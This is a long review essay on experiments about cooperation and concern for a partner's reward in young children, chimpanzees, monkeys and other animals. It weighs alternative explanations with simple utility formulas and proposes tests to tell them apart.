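Even if the chimpanzees' behaviour fits the idea that they valued their companions' food, they might have pulled because they liked pulling. They pulled less in the control, when nobody needed it, which makes the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. But a later experiment with a different apparatus gave sceptics stronger evidence. One group of chimpanzees could release a box of food to a recipient, while for another group the same action kept the recipient from getting food. The chimpanzees acted regardless of the effect on their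 partner, and the experimenters concluded that apparent generosity could be a by-product of how a task is set up. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018) rejected that conclusion in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*.

*Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items* (Melis, Warneken and colleagues, 2010) found that chimpanzees helped others get food mainly when the recipient was trying to get it or seeking the helper's attention. A chimpanzee that estimates what its companion wants would use such signs, but so would one that had simply learned to act when another ape reaches. Greenberg's chimpanzees helped without any request, which favours the first explanation, though they may have learned during earlier trials when to pull.

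### Relief when somebody else helps

Helping behaviour can't easily show whether the helper wants the other individual to be better off or wants to be the one who helps. Robert Hepach, a developmental psychologist, and his colleagues tried to distinguish these motives by measuring pupils, which widen when a person or an ape is aroused. Tomasello describes the results.

Young children's pupils widened, a sign of arousal, when they watched an adult who needed help. Then the child helped, a third person helped, or nobody did. The children's arousal returned to its starting level equally well whether they or the third person had helped, but they were less settled when nobody had. Chimpanzees, by contrast, seemed more satisfied when they had helped another chimpanzee themselves than when a third party had. Tomasello infers that chimpanzees partly want credit for helping, which may win them a friend,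 while children want the person to get the help she needs.

We would expect the children's result if they valued the adult's reward, because in the formula that reward counts the same whoever brings it about. A child who wanted credit, or who felt bound to help in person, should have been less satisfied when somebody else helped. The child and the adult weren't partners in a joint activity, so a commitment to finish one couldn't explain the child's relief.

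Pupil size reflects arousal, and calling the change "satisfaction" is an interpretation. An unfinished action may bother a child, and she may relax once it is completed, whoever benefits. To test this, an experimenter could have the third person pick up the object the adult wanted and give it to someone with no use for it. The action would be complete, but a child who cared about the adult should still be uneasy. The chimpanzees' preference for helping in person has a similar alternative explanation, since an animal ready to act may settle down more once it has acted.

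The child also doesn't have to do anything to feel this relief. With w = 0.05, she might well be relieved to see somebody helped and still not work to help them herself. The pupil studies therefore support a weight above zero, but do not show that it was large enough to keep Hamann's older children working at the apparatus.

In another comparison from Tomasello's review, chimpanzees and three-year-olds saw an individual reach for one of two tools, and they knew that tool didn't work. The chimpanzees fetched the tool he was reaching for, while the children fetched the one he needed. The chimpanzees could have done this by responding to the reach alone. The children had to consider what the tool was for, so they seem to have estimated which outcome would be better for him even though he was reaching for the other tool.

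### Keeping an agreement

Joint commitment is the most developed alternative to the explanation that the child values her partner's reward. On this view, a child who already has her own reward keeps working because she owes it to her partner, even if she doesn't much care whether he gets his.

Three-year-olds behave as if commitments matter. In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009) tempted children away from a game with an adult by offering a more enticing alternative. Children who had made a commitment to the adult were less likely to leave than those who had not. When they did leave, they were more likely to let her know they were leaving, look back at her nervously or return soon after.

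*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) describes another experiment, in which 36 three-year-olds did puzzles with or near a large puppet operated by an adult. Half the children agreed to play with the puppet and then did a puzzle with it on a shared board. The others did a puzzle on their own board while the adult had the puppet do an identical one nearby. The experimenter promised each player a reward for finishing. During the experiment, the adult had the puppet stop to fix its cap, knock over a board, take the last puzzle pieces against the rules and show reluctance to do its part.

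Children in the shared game were more likely than those in the other group to wait for the puppet, to help when it needed help and to take over its role. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they told on the puppet for cheating or how equally they divided the reward.

The child's help with the fallen board is hard to interpret because in the shared game the board was hers as well as the puppet's, so even a selfish child had a reason to pick up the pieces. In the separate games, only the puppet's board fell. Waiting while the puppet fixed its cap is better evidence of commitment, because the child gained nothing by it. But it is weak evidence about whether she valued the puppet's reward, since waiting did almost nothing to bring that reward closer.

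Winter and Tomasello (2024) say the puzzle study also showed that committed children helped a partner get a reward after receiving their own. The session described above couldn't have tested this because its players got their reward only at the end, so Hamann's experiment remains the more direct evidence. Winter and Tomasello also describe an experiment by Kachel and Tomasello in which an adult tried to lure 3-year-olds away from a game with a partner using an exciting toy. Again, the children who had made a joint commitment resisted more often.

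Li and colleagues report that 3-year-olds are more likely to take leave of a partner before going if an adult has described the activity as something "we" are doing together than as something "you" and "I" are doing side by side. The wording doesn't change what the partner stands to gain, so the effect looks more like c than w. Vasil and Tomasello (2022) attribute children's behaviour after joint commitments to a developing sense that "we" are in this together, which brings obligations.

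It is less clear what creates the obligation. In both Gräfenhain experiments, the committed children had agreed to play and had also played together, so either could have made the difference. Hamann's pairs persisted without a verbal agreement, which suggests that working together can be enough.

### Being expected to carry on

Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, think 3-year-olds may not understand commitments in the strict sense. A strict commitment requires one person to give an assurance and another to acknowledge it, and both must know that this has happened. Michael and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged 5 to 10 heard a story about Fiona, who goes to the swimming pool and is disappointed not to find Peter, who has stayed at home. In one version the two had agreed to meet, and in the other they had not. Only the oldest children, who averaged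 nine and a half, judged Peter naughtier when he had broken an agreement.

They propose a simpler state that could explain what younger children do. When one person has a goal she can't easily reach without another's contribution, the other has a sense of commitment to the extent that he is motivated to contribute by his belief that she expects him to. For example, a man standing by the buttons in an elevator may feel he should hold the door for a woman running towards it, although he has promised her nothing. Unlike a strict commitment, which either exists or doesn't, this sense comes in degrees. It can grow when two people have done something together many times, when one relies on the other, or when one has put in a lot of effort.

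Hamann's apparatus has the same structure. The unlucky child wants his prize, can't get it alone and has probably come to expect his partner to keep working. He would have had less reason to expect help in the control, which might be why the older children helped less readily there. If so, the child who already has her prize represents some of what her partner wants and expects, but his prize need not add to her own reward.

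It still matters why she responds to his expectation. If she minds his disappointment because it is bad for him, she values his welfare after all, but if she wants to avoid a complaint, she is looking after her own comfort. Michael and colleagues' definition covers both motives.

### Reputation and fun

A child who already has her prize may also keep working because she doesn't want her partner or the experimenter to think badly of her. Li and colleagues argue that children want to be good group members not only to look good but also because they take on their group's values and want to live up to them. This is mainly a theory of how the motive evolved, and it hasn't been tested on children who get their prize early. Preschoolers do persist longer at a task when they believe they are doing it with someone who is absent, so they don't seem to need a partner watching, though an adult might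 still find out if they quit. A child who keeps working to live up to her own standards may help her partner get his prize without the prize affecting her decision.

Alternatively, a child who already has her reward may keep working because she is enjoying herself. Much younger children enjoy joint games too, so if this were the whole explanation, we might expect the 2.5-year-olds to have carried on as well. But most of the evidence that toddlers enjoy joint games comes from play with adults, and another toddler may be less fun, which weakens this argument.

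Stengelin, Hepach and Haun, in *Cultural variation in young children’s social motivation for peer collaboration*, found that German children sought out collaboration with peers, while children of the Hai||om, a people in Namibia, preferred to act alone. If a child who already has their reward stays at the apparatus for the company, Hai||om children should leave sooner than German children. If they stayed just as long, company would be a poor explanation. The difference between the groups is also a reason not to assume that results from German children, such as those in the 2013 puzzle study, hold for children everywhere.

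### Letting the child off

In Hamann's experiment, the partner still wanted his prize, and no one had released the child who already had a reward from the commitment to help. A child who valued the partner's reward and a child who kept commitments would therefore both keep working. To separate these motives, an experimenter would have to vary independently whether the partner still wants the prize and whether the child has been released. The table gives the predictions for a child who has only one of the motives, strongly enough to outweigh the effort.

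| Partner still wants the prize | Partner has released her | Child who only values his reward | Child who only keeps commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Goes on | Goes on |
| Yes | Yes | Goes on | Stops |
| No | No | Stops | Goes on, or asks to stop |
| No | Yes | Stops | Stops |

The second row would be the most informative. In it, the partner says "you can stop now if you like" but keeps reaching for his prize, which he still can't get without the child's help. If she keeps working even though she already has her own prize, she is probably doing it for his sake. If she stops as soon as he releases her, but keeps working when he doesn't release her, she was keeping a commitment. A child with both motives might keep working in every row but the last, and work less hard in the second and third rows than in the first. A child who only enjoys the activity should keep working in all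 four.

The partner's release must not suggest that he has lost interest in the prize, or even a child who cared about him would stop. The experimenter could check by asking the paid child what her partner wants. She would also have to understand that the release applies to her. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) investigated whether young children know that joint commitments and their obligations can be dissolved. Three-year-olds protest less when a partner takes leave than when he abandons the activity abruptly, so they partly understand how to leave properly. But they may have trouble recognizing which reasons justify releasing a partner, so the test might work better with somewhat older children.

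A child might also keep working after being released because she wants to look generous. The experimenter could control for this by giving her a hidden lever that takes some effort to pull and delivers the partner's prize, and by making it clear that nobody will know who pulled it.

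## Choosing to work together and dividing the result

In most of the experiments so far, the children and apes were already playing or working with someone when researchers tested them. If joint success is rewarding in itself, they should also choose to work with a partner when they could earn the same food alone, and care how the two divide what they earn.

Choosing to work together is evidence about w only if the choice changes what the partner gets.

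### A rope with two ends

In *Children, but not chimpanzees, prefer to collaborate*, Rekers, Haun and Tomasello (2011) gave three-year-old German children and chimpanzees at a Congolese sanctuary a choice between two boards of food (gummy frogs for the children, bananas for the chimpanzees). They could get one board by pulling both ends of a rope themselves, or the other by pulling one end of a rope while a partner in the next room pulled the other end, but they could not get both boards. Max Planck Society's *Children prefer cooperation* (2011) reports that the children worked with the partner more than 78% of the time and the chimpanzees about 58% of the time, which is close to chance.

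Valuing the partner's food can't explain why the children preferred the joint board. According to Moir (2011), writing in a student science magazine, the partner received food whichever board the child chose. A child with a high w therefore had no reason to prefer the joint board. If she also wanted to spare her partner the effort of pulling, she should have worked alone.

The researchers wondered whether the children disliked a partner getting something for nothing. In a second study, the child never saw her partner receive food, and children still chose to work together 81% of the time. That makes resentment of a free-rider a less likely explanation, although a child who can't see what her partner gets may assume that he earns something only when he pulls. The children most likely enjoyed the company or the shared pulling.

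The chimpanzees' 58% could mean that all of them were indifferent, or that some liked working with a partner and others disliked it. In another experiment, Bullinger and her colleagues (2011) found that chimpanzees preferred to work alone, and suggested that chimpanzees, unlike children, may treat a partner as a social tool.

### A bonus for acting together

Curioni, Voinov and colleagues (2022), in *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly*, found that human adults also strongly preferred to act together in a task where doing so took longer and succeeded less often than acting alone.

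Curioni (2022), in *What makes us act together?*, proposes a model of such decisions. Her example is someone carrying ten boxes of books up to a new flat. A friend could share the weight, but then the two have to coordinate their steps on a narrow staircase. Her model sets these costs of coordination against any benefits of acting together, including benefits beyond getting the books upstairs. In a simple form:

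u = own reward − own costs + j

Here j is the value to the chooser of doing the task together, and it is zero if she works alone. The earlier term c represents a reason to finish a joint activity, whereas j can represent a reason to start one.

Curioni lists benefits such as affiliation, a better reputation, future favours and someone to share responsibility if things go wrong. Each of these could make j positive for a person who does not know what her partner gains. Curioni leaves open whether people weigh such benefits against physical effort on a common scale, and whether the value of acting together depends on their history with the partner.

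Infants may expect other people to have a preference like this. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) showed 14-month-olds animations of two simple figures, each of which ate a red apple after clearing a way through some blocks. One figure chose between two routes and the other followed. The researchers measured how long the infants looked, because infants tend to look longer at unexpected events. Each experiment had 24 infants.

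| Harder route (for each figure) | Easier route (for each figure) | Looking time, harder route | Looking time, easier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pushes, alone | One push, alone | 10.3 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Three pushes, together | One push, alone | 6.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Three pushes, together | Two pushes, together | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds (no reliable difference) |

When both routes meant working alone, the infants seemed to expect the figure to take the easier one. When the harder route meant moving one large block with a partner, they seemed to expect the figure to take that route.

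Both figures got an apple on either route, so again the partner's food can't explain the choice of the joint route, which only made the partner work harder. Suppose an apple is worth R and each push takes away 1. For a figure that gives its partner's reward a weight of w, the easy route is worth (1 + w)(R − 1) and the joint route (1 + w)(R − 3) + j, where j is the figure's own enjoyment of working together. It chooses the joint route only if j is above 2(1 + w), so the more it cares about its partner, the more it has to enjoy working together. If the partner enjoys it just as much, j only has to be above 2, whatever the value of w.

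The third experiment is hard to explain with a bonus. Both routes were joint, so j should have cancelled out and the infants should have expected the easier one. They may have been following a simpler rule, such as expecting figures to act together whenever they can, or the difference between two pushes and three may have been too small for them to notice.

Vizmathy and colleagues also acknowledge that the routes looked different. In the second experiment, one route had a single large block and the other had two small ones with a barrier between them. This difference could have affected how long the infants looked. We also can't tell from what infants expect of animated figures what they would choose for themselves.

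### Toys earned together

Dividing a prize is a better test of w, because one child can have more only if the other has less. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, studied pairs of two- and three-year-olds who ended up with unequal numbers of toys. In the main condition, the children had pulled together to get them. In one control, each child had pulled a separate rope and done the same amount of work. In the other, neither child had worked for the toys.

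Three-year-olds who had received unequal numbers of toys evened them out in 75% of trials after working together and in 25% after working side by side. The luckier children also kept most of the toys after a windfall, according to Max Planck Society's *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011). Children usually start sharing windfalls fairly when they are five to seven years old.

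A belief in equal reward for equal work would have led the children to share in the side-by-side condition too, since both had worked equally hard there, and so would a fixed w. Suppose the lucky child has three marbles and the other has one, and that a child's first marble is worth 4 to her, the second 3 and the third 2. If the lucky child gives one away, she loses 2 and her partner gains 3, so she shares if w is above 2/3, regardless of how they got the marbles. The children who kept working after receiving their own prize pose the same problem for a fixed w.

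In a European Commission summary of the research, Katharina Hamann suggests that children's first sense of distributive justice may be that people who work together should divide the spoils equally. A child could follow that rule by counting marbles, without estimating how much her partner wants them. An experimenter could test this with a partner who is plainly bored by marbles. A child following the rule would still hand one over, while a child who valued her partner's reward would have little reason to.

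The children may also have shared so that their partner would work with them again. Melis and colleagues compared how children and chimpanzees take turns, and argue that people are adapted to think strategically about keeping a partner, because partners need incentives to continue collaborating. A child who can pull her own rope doesn't need a partner, which would explain why side-by-side work led to less sharing. Warneken and colleagues (2011) found that three-year-olds share mostly equally after joint work even when one of them could easily take everything, but a child thinking about the next round might also share equally.

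Melis, Schneider and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way*, found no such effect in chimpanzees, whose sharing followed the same pattern whether they had obtained the food jointly or individually. The comparison isn't exact, because the children in Hamann's study shared marbles, which may be easier to part with than food. Hamann replied in National Geographic's *Children share when they work together chimps do not* that other experiments had compared food with non-food items and that children shared both. She also told Science News that the chimpanzees in her study thoroughly understood the device.

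### Children who would rather work alone

The children who preferred the joint rope and shared their toys were all German. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun found that Hai||om children in Namibia preferred to act alone, as Bullinger's chimpanzees did. This is a serious problem for any claim that humans in general like joint work and chimpanzees don't.

The Hai||om are not uncooperative. *Children's risk preferences vary across sexes, social contexts, and cultures* (Stengelin, Maurits and colleagues, 2024) describes their communities as having a tradition of hunting and gathering and a strong egalitarian ethos. Adults there raise children to be psychologically autonomous. A child from such a community may work alone because she is used to making her own decisions, and still care how others fare. In the formulas, her j could be low or negative while her w is as high as anyone's.

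Attitudes to risk might also contribute. In the 2024 study, 144 Hai||om and Ovambo children, aged six to ten, chose between a ball containing one sweet and a ball that was equally likely to contain two sweets or none. The Ovambo, who are neighbours of the Hai||om, traditionally farm and herd, and put more emphasis on hierarchy and family ties. Children from both groups tended to avoid the gamble, the Hai||om more so. Relying on another child is also a gamble, so a cautious child could find working alone more attractive. But a child who avoids gambling for sweets may still be willing to rely on a friend.

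### Chimpanzees that help and chimpanzees that withhold

Wild chimpanzees share meat, often after others have begged for it, and more readily with those they have a bond with. A chimpanzee that gives in to begging may only want to be left alone. Sharing more readily with a bonded partner could mean that the chimpanzee values the partner's reward, or that it shares to get favours later.

In experiments by Greenberg and by Melis, chimpanzees helped others get food when it took only a little effort. Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access*, created a situation where generosity meant giving up food. They built a seesaw that carried food down to one of two places, one that only the chimpanzee being tested could reach and one that a dominant groupmate could reach too. The chimpanzee being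 tested could pull one rope to tilt the seesaw the other way, then pull another to release the food.

The ten chimpanzees redirected the food in 25.9% of trials when it was heading for the shared place, and in 9.6% when it was heading for the private one. They did this much more often when they started next to the tilting rope than when they started on the far side and had to walk past the release rope without pulling it. From the far side, they tilted the seesaw in 7.1% of trials, always towards the private place. Assuming equal numbers of each type of trial, the published percentages imply that chimpanzees starting next to the tilting rope redirected food away from the dominant about 38% of the time and towards the dominant about 19% of the time.

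The same action could give the dominant chimpanzee access to the food or take it away, so the chimpanzees weren't just pulling ropes for the sake of it. In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees had released or blocked a partner's food, apparently without regard for the effect. Here their own food was at stake, and they took account of who could reach it.

These results are compatible with a chimpanzee caring quite a lot about its groupmate. When a piece of banana went to the shared place, the chimpanzee got 0.25 of it on average and the dominant got 0.75. When the chimpanzee redirected the piece to the private place, it got 0.97 and the dominant got nothing. The chimpanzee therefore gained 0.72 and the dominant lost 0.75, so redirecting is worthwhile if the chimpanzee gives the dominant's reward any weight w below 0.96 relative to its own. With five peanuts, the chimpanzee gained 1.90 and the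 dominant lost 2.28, so the limit is about 0.83. A chimpanzee with w = 0.2 would keep the food for itself here and still make a small effort to help a companion in Greenberg's experiment.

The trials in which the chimpanzees left the food heading for the shared place also don't show generosity. Generous chimpanzees should have left it there wherever they started, but their starting position made a large difference. Kaufhold and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between wanting more food and avoiding a fight over it. The design also can't rule out spite, a w below zero. An experimenter could test for spite by letting a chimpanzee take food away from a groupmate without being able to eat it.

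### Leaving a sure thing for a better one

*Pet dogs prefer to work alone* (2026) points out a weakness of experiments in which animals pull ropes together. An animal can succeed by learning to pull whenever a partner is nearby, and it gets nothing if it doesn't cooperate. A stag hunt gives each player a safe alternative. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a stag together, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone catches nothing.

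*Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game* (Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which two chimpanzees were each eating a low-value food when a better one appeared that they could get only by working together. Both went for it in 91% of trials. Usually one simply left its food first and the other followed.

Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, made the game riskier. They offered a better "hare", so players lost more if they tried for the stag and failed, and removed the sounds that had signalled the stag's arrival and the partner's departure. In half the trials, a barrier also kept the partners from seeing each other until both had reached the stag. Four-year-olds also played a low-risk and a high-risk version, with cereal as the hare and gummy bears as the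 stag.

| Players | Version | Both went for the stag | Communicated while both were still at the hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Low risk | 91% | Never |
| Chimpanzees | High risk | 53% | Never |
| Children | Low risk | About 96% | 4.2% |
| Children | High risk | 84.7% | 47.9% |

The chimpanzees' success with the barrier fell most among those that had first played without it, which suggests that at least these animals had been relying on seeing a leader go first. The children instead talked to each other, typically saying something like "the balls are there!" (the gummy bears were inside red balls). Tomasello takes the chimpanzees' silence as evidence that they don't agree on a joint goal before pursuing it, whereas children often do.

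If the stag is worth S to each player, the hare is worth H, and the partner will come with probability p, a selfish leader should leave the hare when p × S > H. With a stag worth 4 and a hare worth 1, she needs to be more than 25% sure that her partner will come. If the hare is worth 2, she needs to be more than 50% sure. If she also values her partner's reward, with weight w relative to her own, the condition becomes p × S × (1 + w) > H, because a partner who went for the stag would lose his share if she stayed behind. With w = 1/2 and a hare worth 2, she needs to be only a third sure. If she sees her partner already at the stag, the decision is easy even if she doesn't value his reward at all.

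A follower needs to know only that the leader has left the hare, but the leader has to guess whether the follower will come. Duguid and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may do this by assuming that their partner shares their preferences, which would be a simple way of representing a partner's reward. But the chimpanzees left the hare more often in later trials, so they may just have learned that partners tend to come.

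The children's messages are better evidence that they represent a partner's reward. Telling someone where the balls are works as an invitation only if he wants what is inside them. It doesn't show that the speaker wants him to have it, since she needs him there to get her own reward. Players can also coordinate without a fair division. In *Anything for a cheerio*, capuchin monkeys consistently chose the joint option even when it rewarded the two of them unequally.

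### Counting the partner's effort

Few of these experiments measure how much anyone values a partner's reward. The rope and animated-block experiments are about wanting company, because the partner got the same food either way. Equal sharing after joint work looks mostly like a fairness norm, and the stag hunt is mainly about risk and predicting what a partner will do. The seesaw experiment does involve the partner's reward, but it only puts an upper limit on w.

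Curioni describes experiments by Török and colleagues in which adults consistently chose ways of doing a joint task that reduced the pair's total effort, even when this made their own part less efficient. Someone who accepts 2 extra units of effort to save her partner 3 behaves as if w, the weight she gives her partner's effort relative to her own, were above 2/3. Someone who always minimizes the total behaves as if w were 1. She may be doing it for her partner's sake, or she may just dislike seeing a job done inefficiently. An experimenter could test this by replacing the partner with a machine that visibly expends effort but has nothing to gain, and seeing whether she still tries to save it work.

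## What toddlers, monkeys and mice represent of a partner

A child who keeps pulling for her partner may or may not have an estimate of what he gains. Some researchers therefore look for the representation itself, either in the small mistakes a subject makes because of its partner's task or in neural activity while the partner works or drinks. These studies may show that a child or animal represents what its partner does, where its partner is, or what its partner gains. Only the last bears directly on whether cooperation requires representing a partner's reward, because a model of a partner can consist of actions and positions alone.

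### The joint Simon task

Psychologists use the joint Simon task to test for co-representation, or automatically representing a partner's part of a task as if it were one's own. It builds on a test in which one person presses the right-hand button when she sees, say, red and the left-hand button when she sees green. She also sees a picture of a hand pointing left or right, which she should ignore. She responds more slowly and makes more mistakes when the hand points at the wrong button, which is called the Simon effect.

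The experimenter then takes away the left button. The participant now presses the right button for red and does nothing for green, and the effect disappears, because a hand pointing left no longer prompts a response she can make. When a second person sits down at a left button and responds to green, the effect returns, even though the participant's own task hasn't changed. The usual explanation is that she represents her partner's response as well as her own, so a hand pointing left again prompts a response that competes with hers. Another explanation is that the hand makes her think of the person on the left, and she has trouble working out whose turn it is.

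Earlier studies found the effect in four- and five-year-olds but not in younger children, which suggested that it requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. But marmosets, capuchins, macaques and rats show it too. In *To Merge or not*, Miss, Santharuban and colleagues (2026) suspected that the earlier tests had been too hard for toddlers, so they gave 30 Swiss children aged two to four a version designed for monkeys.

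In this version, each of two piano sequences indicated which of two drawers the child should pull to get a reward, such as a sticker. The sound came from a loudspeaker on the left or the right, which could be on the same side as the correct drawer or not. Like the pointing hand, the loudspeaker's side was irrelevant to the task. Each child did the task in four conditions.

| Condition | Who can pull | Who gets a reward | Simon effect expected from a child who co-represents |
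|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The child, at both drawers | The child | Yes |
| Half | The child, at one drawer | The child | No |
| Joint | Each of two children, at one drawer | Both children | Yes |
| Joint control | The child, at one drawer, beside a partner whose drawer is blocked | The child | No |

The joint control tests whether a partner's mere presence draws attention to one side.

As predicted, the children more often started towards the wrong drawer when the sound came from its side, and this difference was larger in the full and joint conditions than in the other two. Their final choices showed no sign of a joint Simon effect, with errors in 12% to 16% of trials in every condition. Apparently, even the two-year-olds started to respond to the partner's task and then stopped themselves.

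Miss and colleagues conclude that co-representation is present by age two and weakens as children get older. The evidence that it weakens is less convincing, because older children may simply be more accurate. Younger children made more wrong first movements in all four conditions, including the half condition, where they had no partner to co-represent.

The same problem affects the result for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. The researchers measured it by asking children to touch a picture of the sun when they heard "night", and to stand still with their eyes closed despite distracting noises. Children who did well on these tasks made fewer wrong first movements in the joint condition, but they also made fewer in the other three conditions.

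The children took five theory-of-mind tests of increasing difficulty, from understanding that someone else can want something different to understanding that someone can believe something false. Their scores did not predict their wrong first movements in any condition. A child can therefore mix up a partner's task with her own whether or not she is good at working out what other people want or believe.

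### Does merging help?

In the joint Simon task, treating a partner's part as one's own is a hindrance. Pulling one drawer moves the other out of reach, so a child who pulls on her partner's turn loses the reward for both of them. Merging the two roles should be more useful when partners have to do the same thing at the same time, as when they lift the two ends of a sofa. Miss and colleagues argue that good cooperators can switch between merging the roles and keeping them separate.

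They think children do this partly by looking at each other and talking. The children made eye contact more often in the joint condition than in the joint control, and more often asked or told each other whose turn it was. In the joint control, though, the partner couldn't do anything, so there were no turns to work out. The comparison shows that children attend to a partner who has a role in the task, but it doesn't show that eye contact made them more accurate.

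Miss and colleagues also compared the children with ten marmosets, seven capuchins and seven Tonkean macaques that had done the same task. Marmosets are small monkeys that live in groups whose members all help to raise the young. In the joint condition, children chose correctly most often, followed by the marmosets, then the capuchins and macaques. The Simon effect was stronger in the capuchins and macaques, so the species that merged the roles most were the least successful at the task. However, the capuchins and macaques also showed a stronger effect when working alone, and may just have been more easily distracted by where a sound came from.

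In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, Warren, McEwen and Call (2025) describe a simpler explanation for the monkey results. In the joint condition, a correct response by either monkey feeds both, so a monkey learns that its partner's sound also leads to food. It may start to move when it hears that sound because it expects to eat, without representing its partner's task. In the half condition and the joint control, the other sound leads to no food, so it should cause less interference. Warren and colleagues add that the monkeys may not have understood that the task was divided between them.

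An experimenter could test the food explanation by rewarding only the monkey that pulls. If the effect remained, it could not be caused by a monkey expecting food for itself. Even then, the joint Simon task would show only that a monkey represents its partner's action or turn, not whether it represents its partner's food.

### Taking over a partner's job

Warren and colleagues instead looked for a benefit of co-representation. They reasoned that if a chimpanzee had represented its partner's action during a joint task, it should find that action easier to perform when the partner stopped.

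Researchers tested ten chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo with a small see-saw. When it tipped, a grape rolled into a groove, and the chimpanzee could then pull a strip of paper to bring the grape within reach. For five of the chimpanzees, the experimenter tipped the see-saw by hand. For the other five, she looked away and secretly released a string, which let a weighted lever fall on the see-saw and tip it. After 100 trials, the tipping stopped, and the chimpanzees had 12 trials in which they could reach the see-saw themselves.

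Three chimpanzees in each group got the grape at least once, and the groups were about equally successful but used different methods. Two of those that had worked with the experimenter pressed the see-saw down by hand, as she had, and each succeeded six times. The third succeeded once, using the paper strip as a lever. None of the lever group pressed the see-saw by hand. Two used the paper strip and one used a stick, and together they succeeded nine times.

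The difference in method was statistically significant across successful trials, but each chimpanzee used only one method, so the comparison is between six animals. A random split of the six into two groups of three would put both hand-pressers in the partnered group one time in five. Warren and colleagues caution that individual differences could explain the result. The experimenter's hand may also have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to the right part of the see-saw. An earlier experiment by Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello was also inconclusive. Chimpanzees that swapped roles learned the new one 50% faster than those that started with it, but the difference was not significant.

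All ten chimpanzees gestured or called to the experimenter when the see-saw stopped working, for example by tapping the table or pushing their fingers through the mesh. Those that had worked with her didn't gesture or call reliably more than those that had watched the lever. If they had kept track of her role, they should have asked for help before pulling the paper out, when she could still have tipped the grape onto it. They seem to have asked when they ran out of things to try, since they made about 30% more requests after pulling the paper out, when her help was useless.

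The experiment tested, inconclusively, whether chimpanzees represent a partner's action. It didn't test whether they represent a partner's reward, because the experimenter got nothing when the chimpanzee got its grape.

### Neurons that respond to another monkey's juice

The clearest evidence that an animal represents another's reward comes from macaques. In *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex*, Chang, Gariépy and Platt (2012) recorded from single neurons while one monkey chose between images that determined whether juice went to itself, a second monkey, both or neither.

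Chang and colleagues compared three areas at the front of the brain. In the orbitofrontal cortex, they found that most neurons responded to the actor's own juice. The other two areas are parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere. In its sulcus, or groove, most neurons responded when the actor got no juice, whether it went to the other monkey or to nobody, according to *An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology*. In its gyrus, the ridge beside the groove, some neurons responded to juice for the other monkey, some to the actor's own juice and some to both.

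Some cells in the gyrus changed their firing when the other monkey got juice but not when the actor did, so they could not simply have been responding to the flow of juice or to the actor being about to drink. *The role of the midcingulate cortex in monitoring others' decisions* notes that the evidence for such cells came from only one study and that their exact location was uncertain.

Neurons nearby represent other things about a partner. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* describes cells in the medial frontal cortex that respond to another monkey's actions, and others that respond to its errors. *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences* (Basile, Schafroth and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of monkeys playing a repeated cooperation game, in which cingulate neurons encoded what the other player was likely to do next, which is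 a partner model. Anterior cingulate activity during cooperation therefore doesn't show whether an animal is predicting its partner's actions or estimating its partner's reward.

### Caring, envy and a missing constant

The actors' choices are hard to explain with a single weight on the other monkey's reward. They preferred giving juice to the other monkey over giving it to nobody, but preferred drinking alone over both monkeys getting juice. Both preferences disappeared when a collection jar replaced the other monkey.

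Suppose that the juice is worth R to each monkey, and the actor gives the other's reward a weight of w. The four outcomes are then worth:

- R for juice to the actor alone
- R + wR for juice to both
- wR for juice to the other monkey alone
- 0 for juice to neither

Giving the other monkey juice adds wR whether or not the actor also gets juice. The actors preferred giving juice to the other monkey over giving it to nobody, which implies a positive w. They should therefore also have preferred juice for both over juice for themselves alone, but they chose juice for themselves alone. The actor's w seems to change sign when its own juice is at stake. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain these choices, because it predicts the reverse of both preferences.

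*Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* describes another experiment, in which images showed how likely each of two monkeys was to get a reward. A monkey valued its own reward less as its partner's became more likely, but not when an object replaced the partner. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked both monkeys' rewards, while the activity of dopamine neurons deeper in the brain reflected the reduced value of the monkey's own reward.

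Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues (2023), in *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation*, blocked communication between the medial prefrontal cortex and the lateral hypothalamus in monkeys. The monkeys became less sensitive to a partner's reward but no less sensitive to their own. Before the block, they had represented the partner's reward and let it affect their own valuation, as the claim requires, but it had made them value their own reward less.

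Basile and colleagues tested whether the generous preference requires the anterior cingulate. Six macaques saw offers of juice for themselves, for another monkey or for nobody, and could accept each by looking at a target or reject it by looking away. At first, they accepted offers for the other monkey 11 to 13 percentage points more often than offers for nobody. The researchers then destroyed neurons in the anterior cingulate of three of the macaques.

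With the old images, the damaged monkeys' preference fell from 13 points to 6, though the drop could have been due to chance. With new images, two of the three undamaged monkeys developed the preference again and none of the damaged ones did. The damaged monkeys still learned quickly which new image meant juice for themselves, so they hadn't lost the ability to learn about rewards in general.

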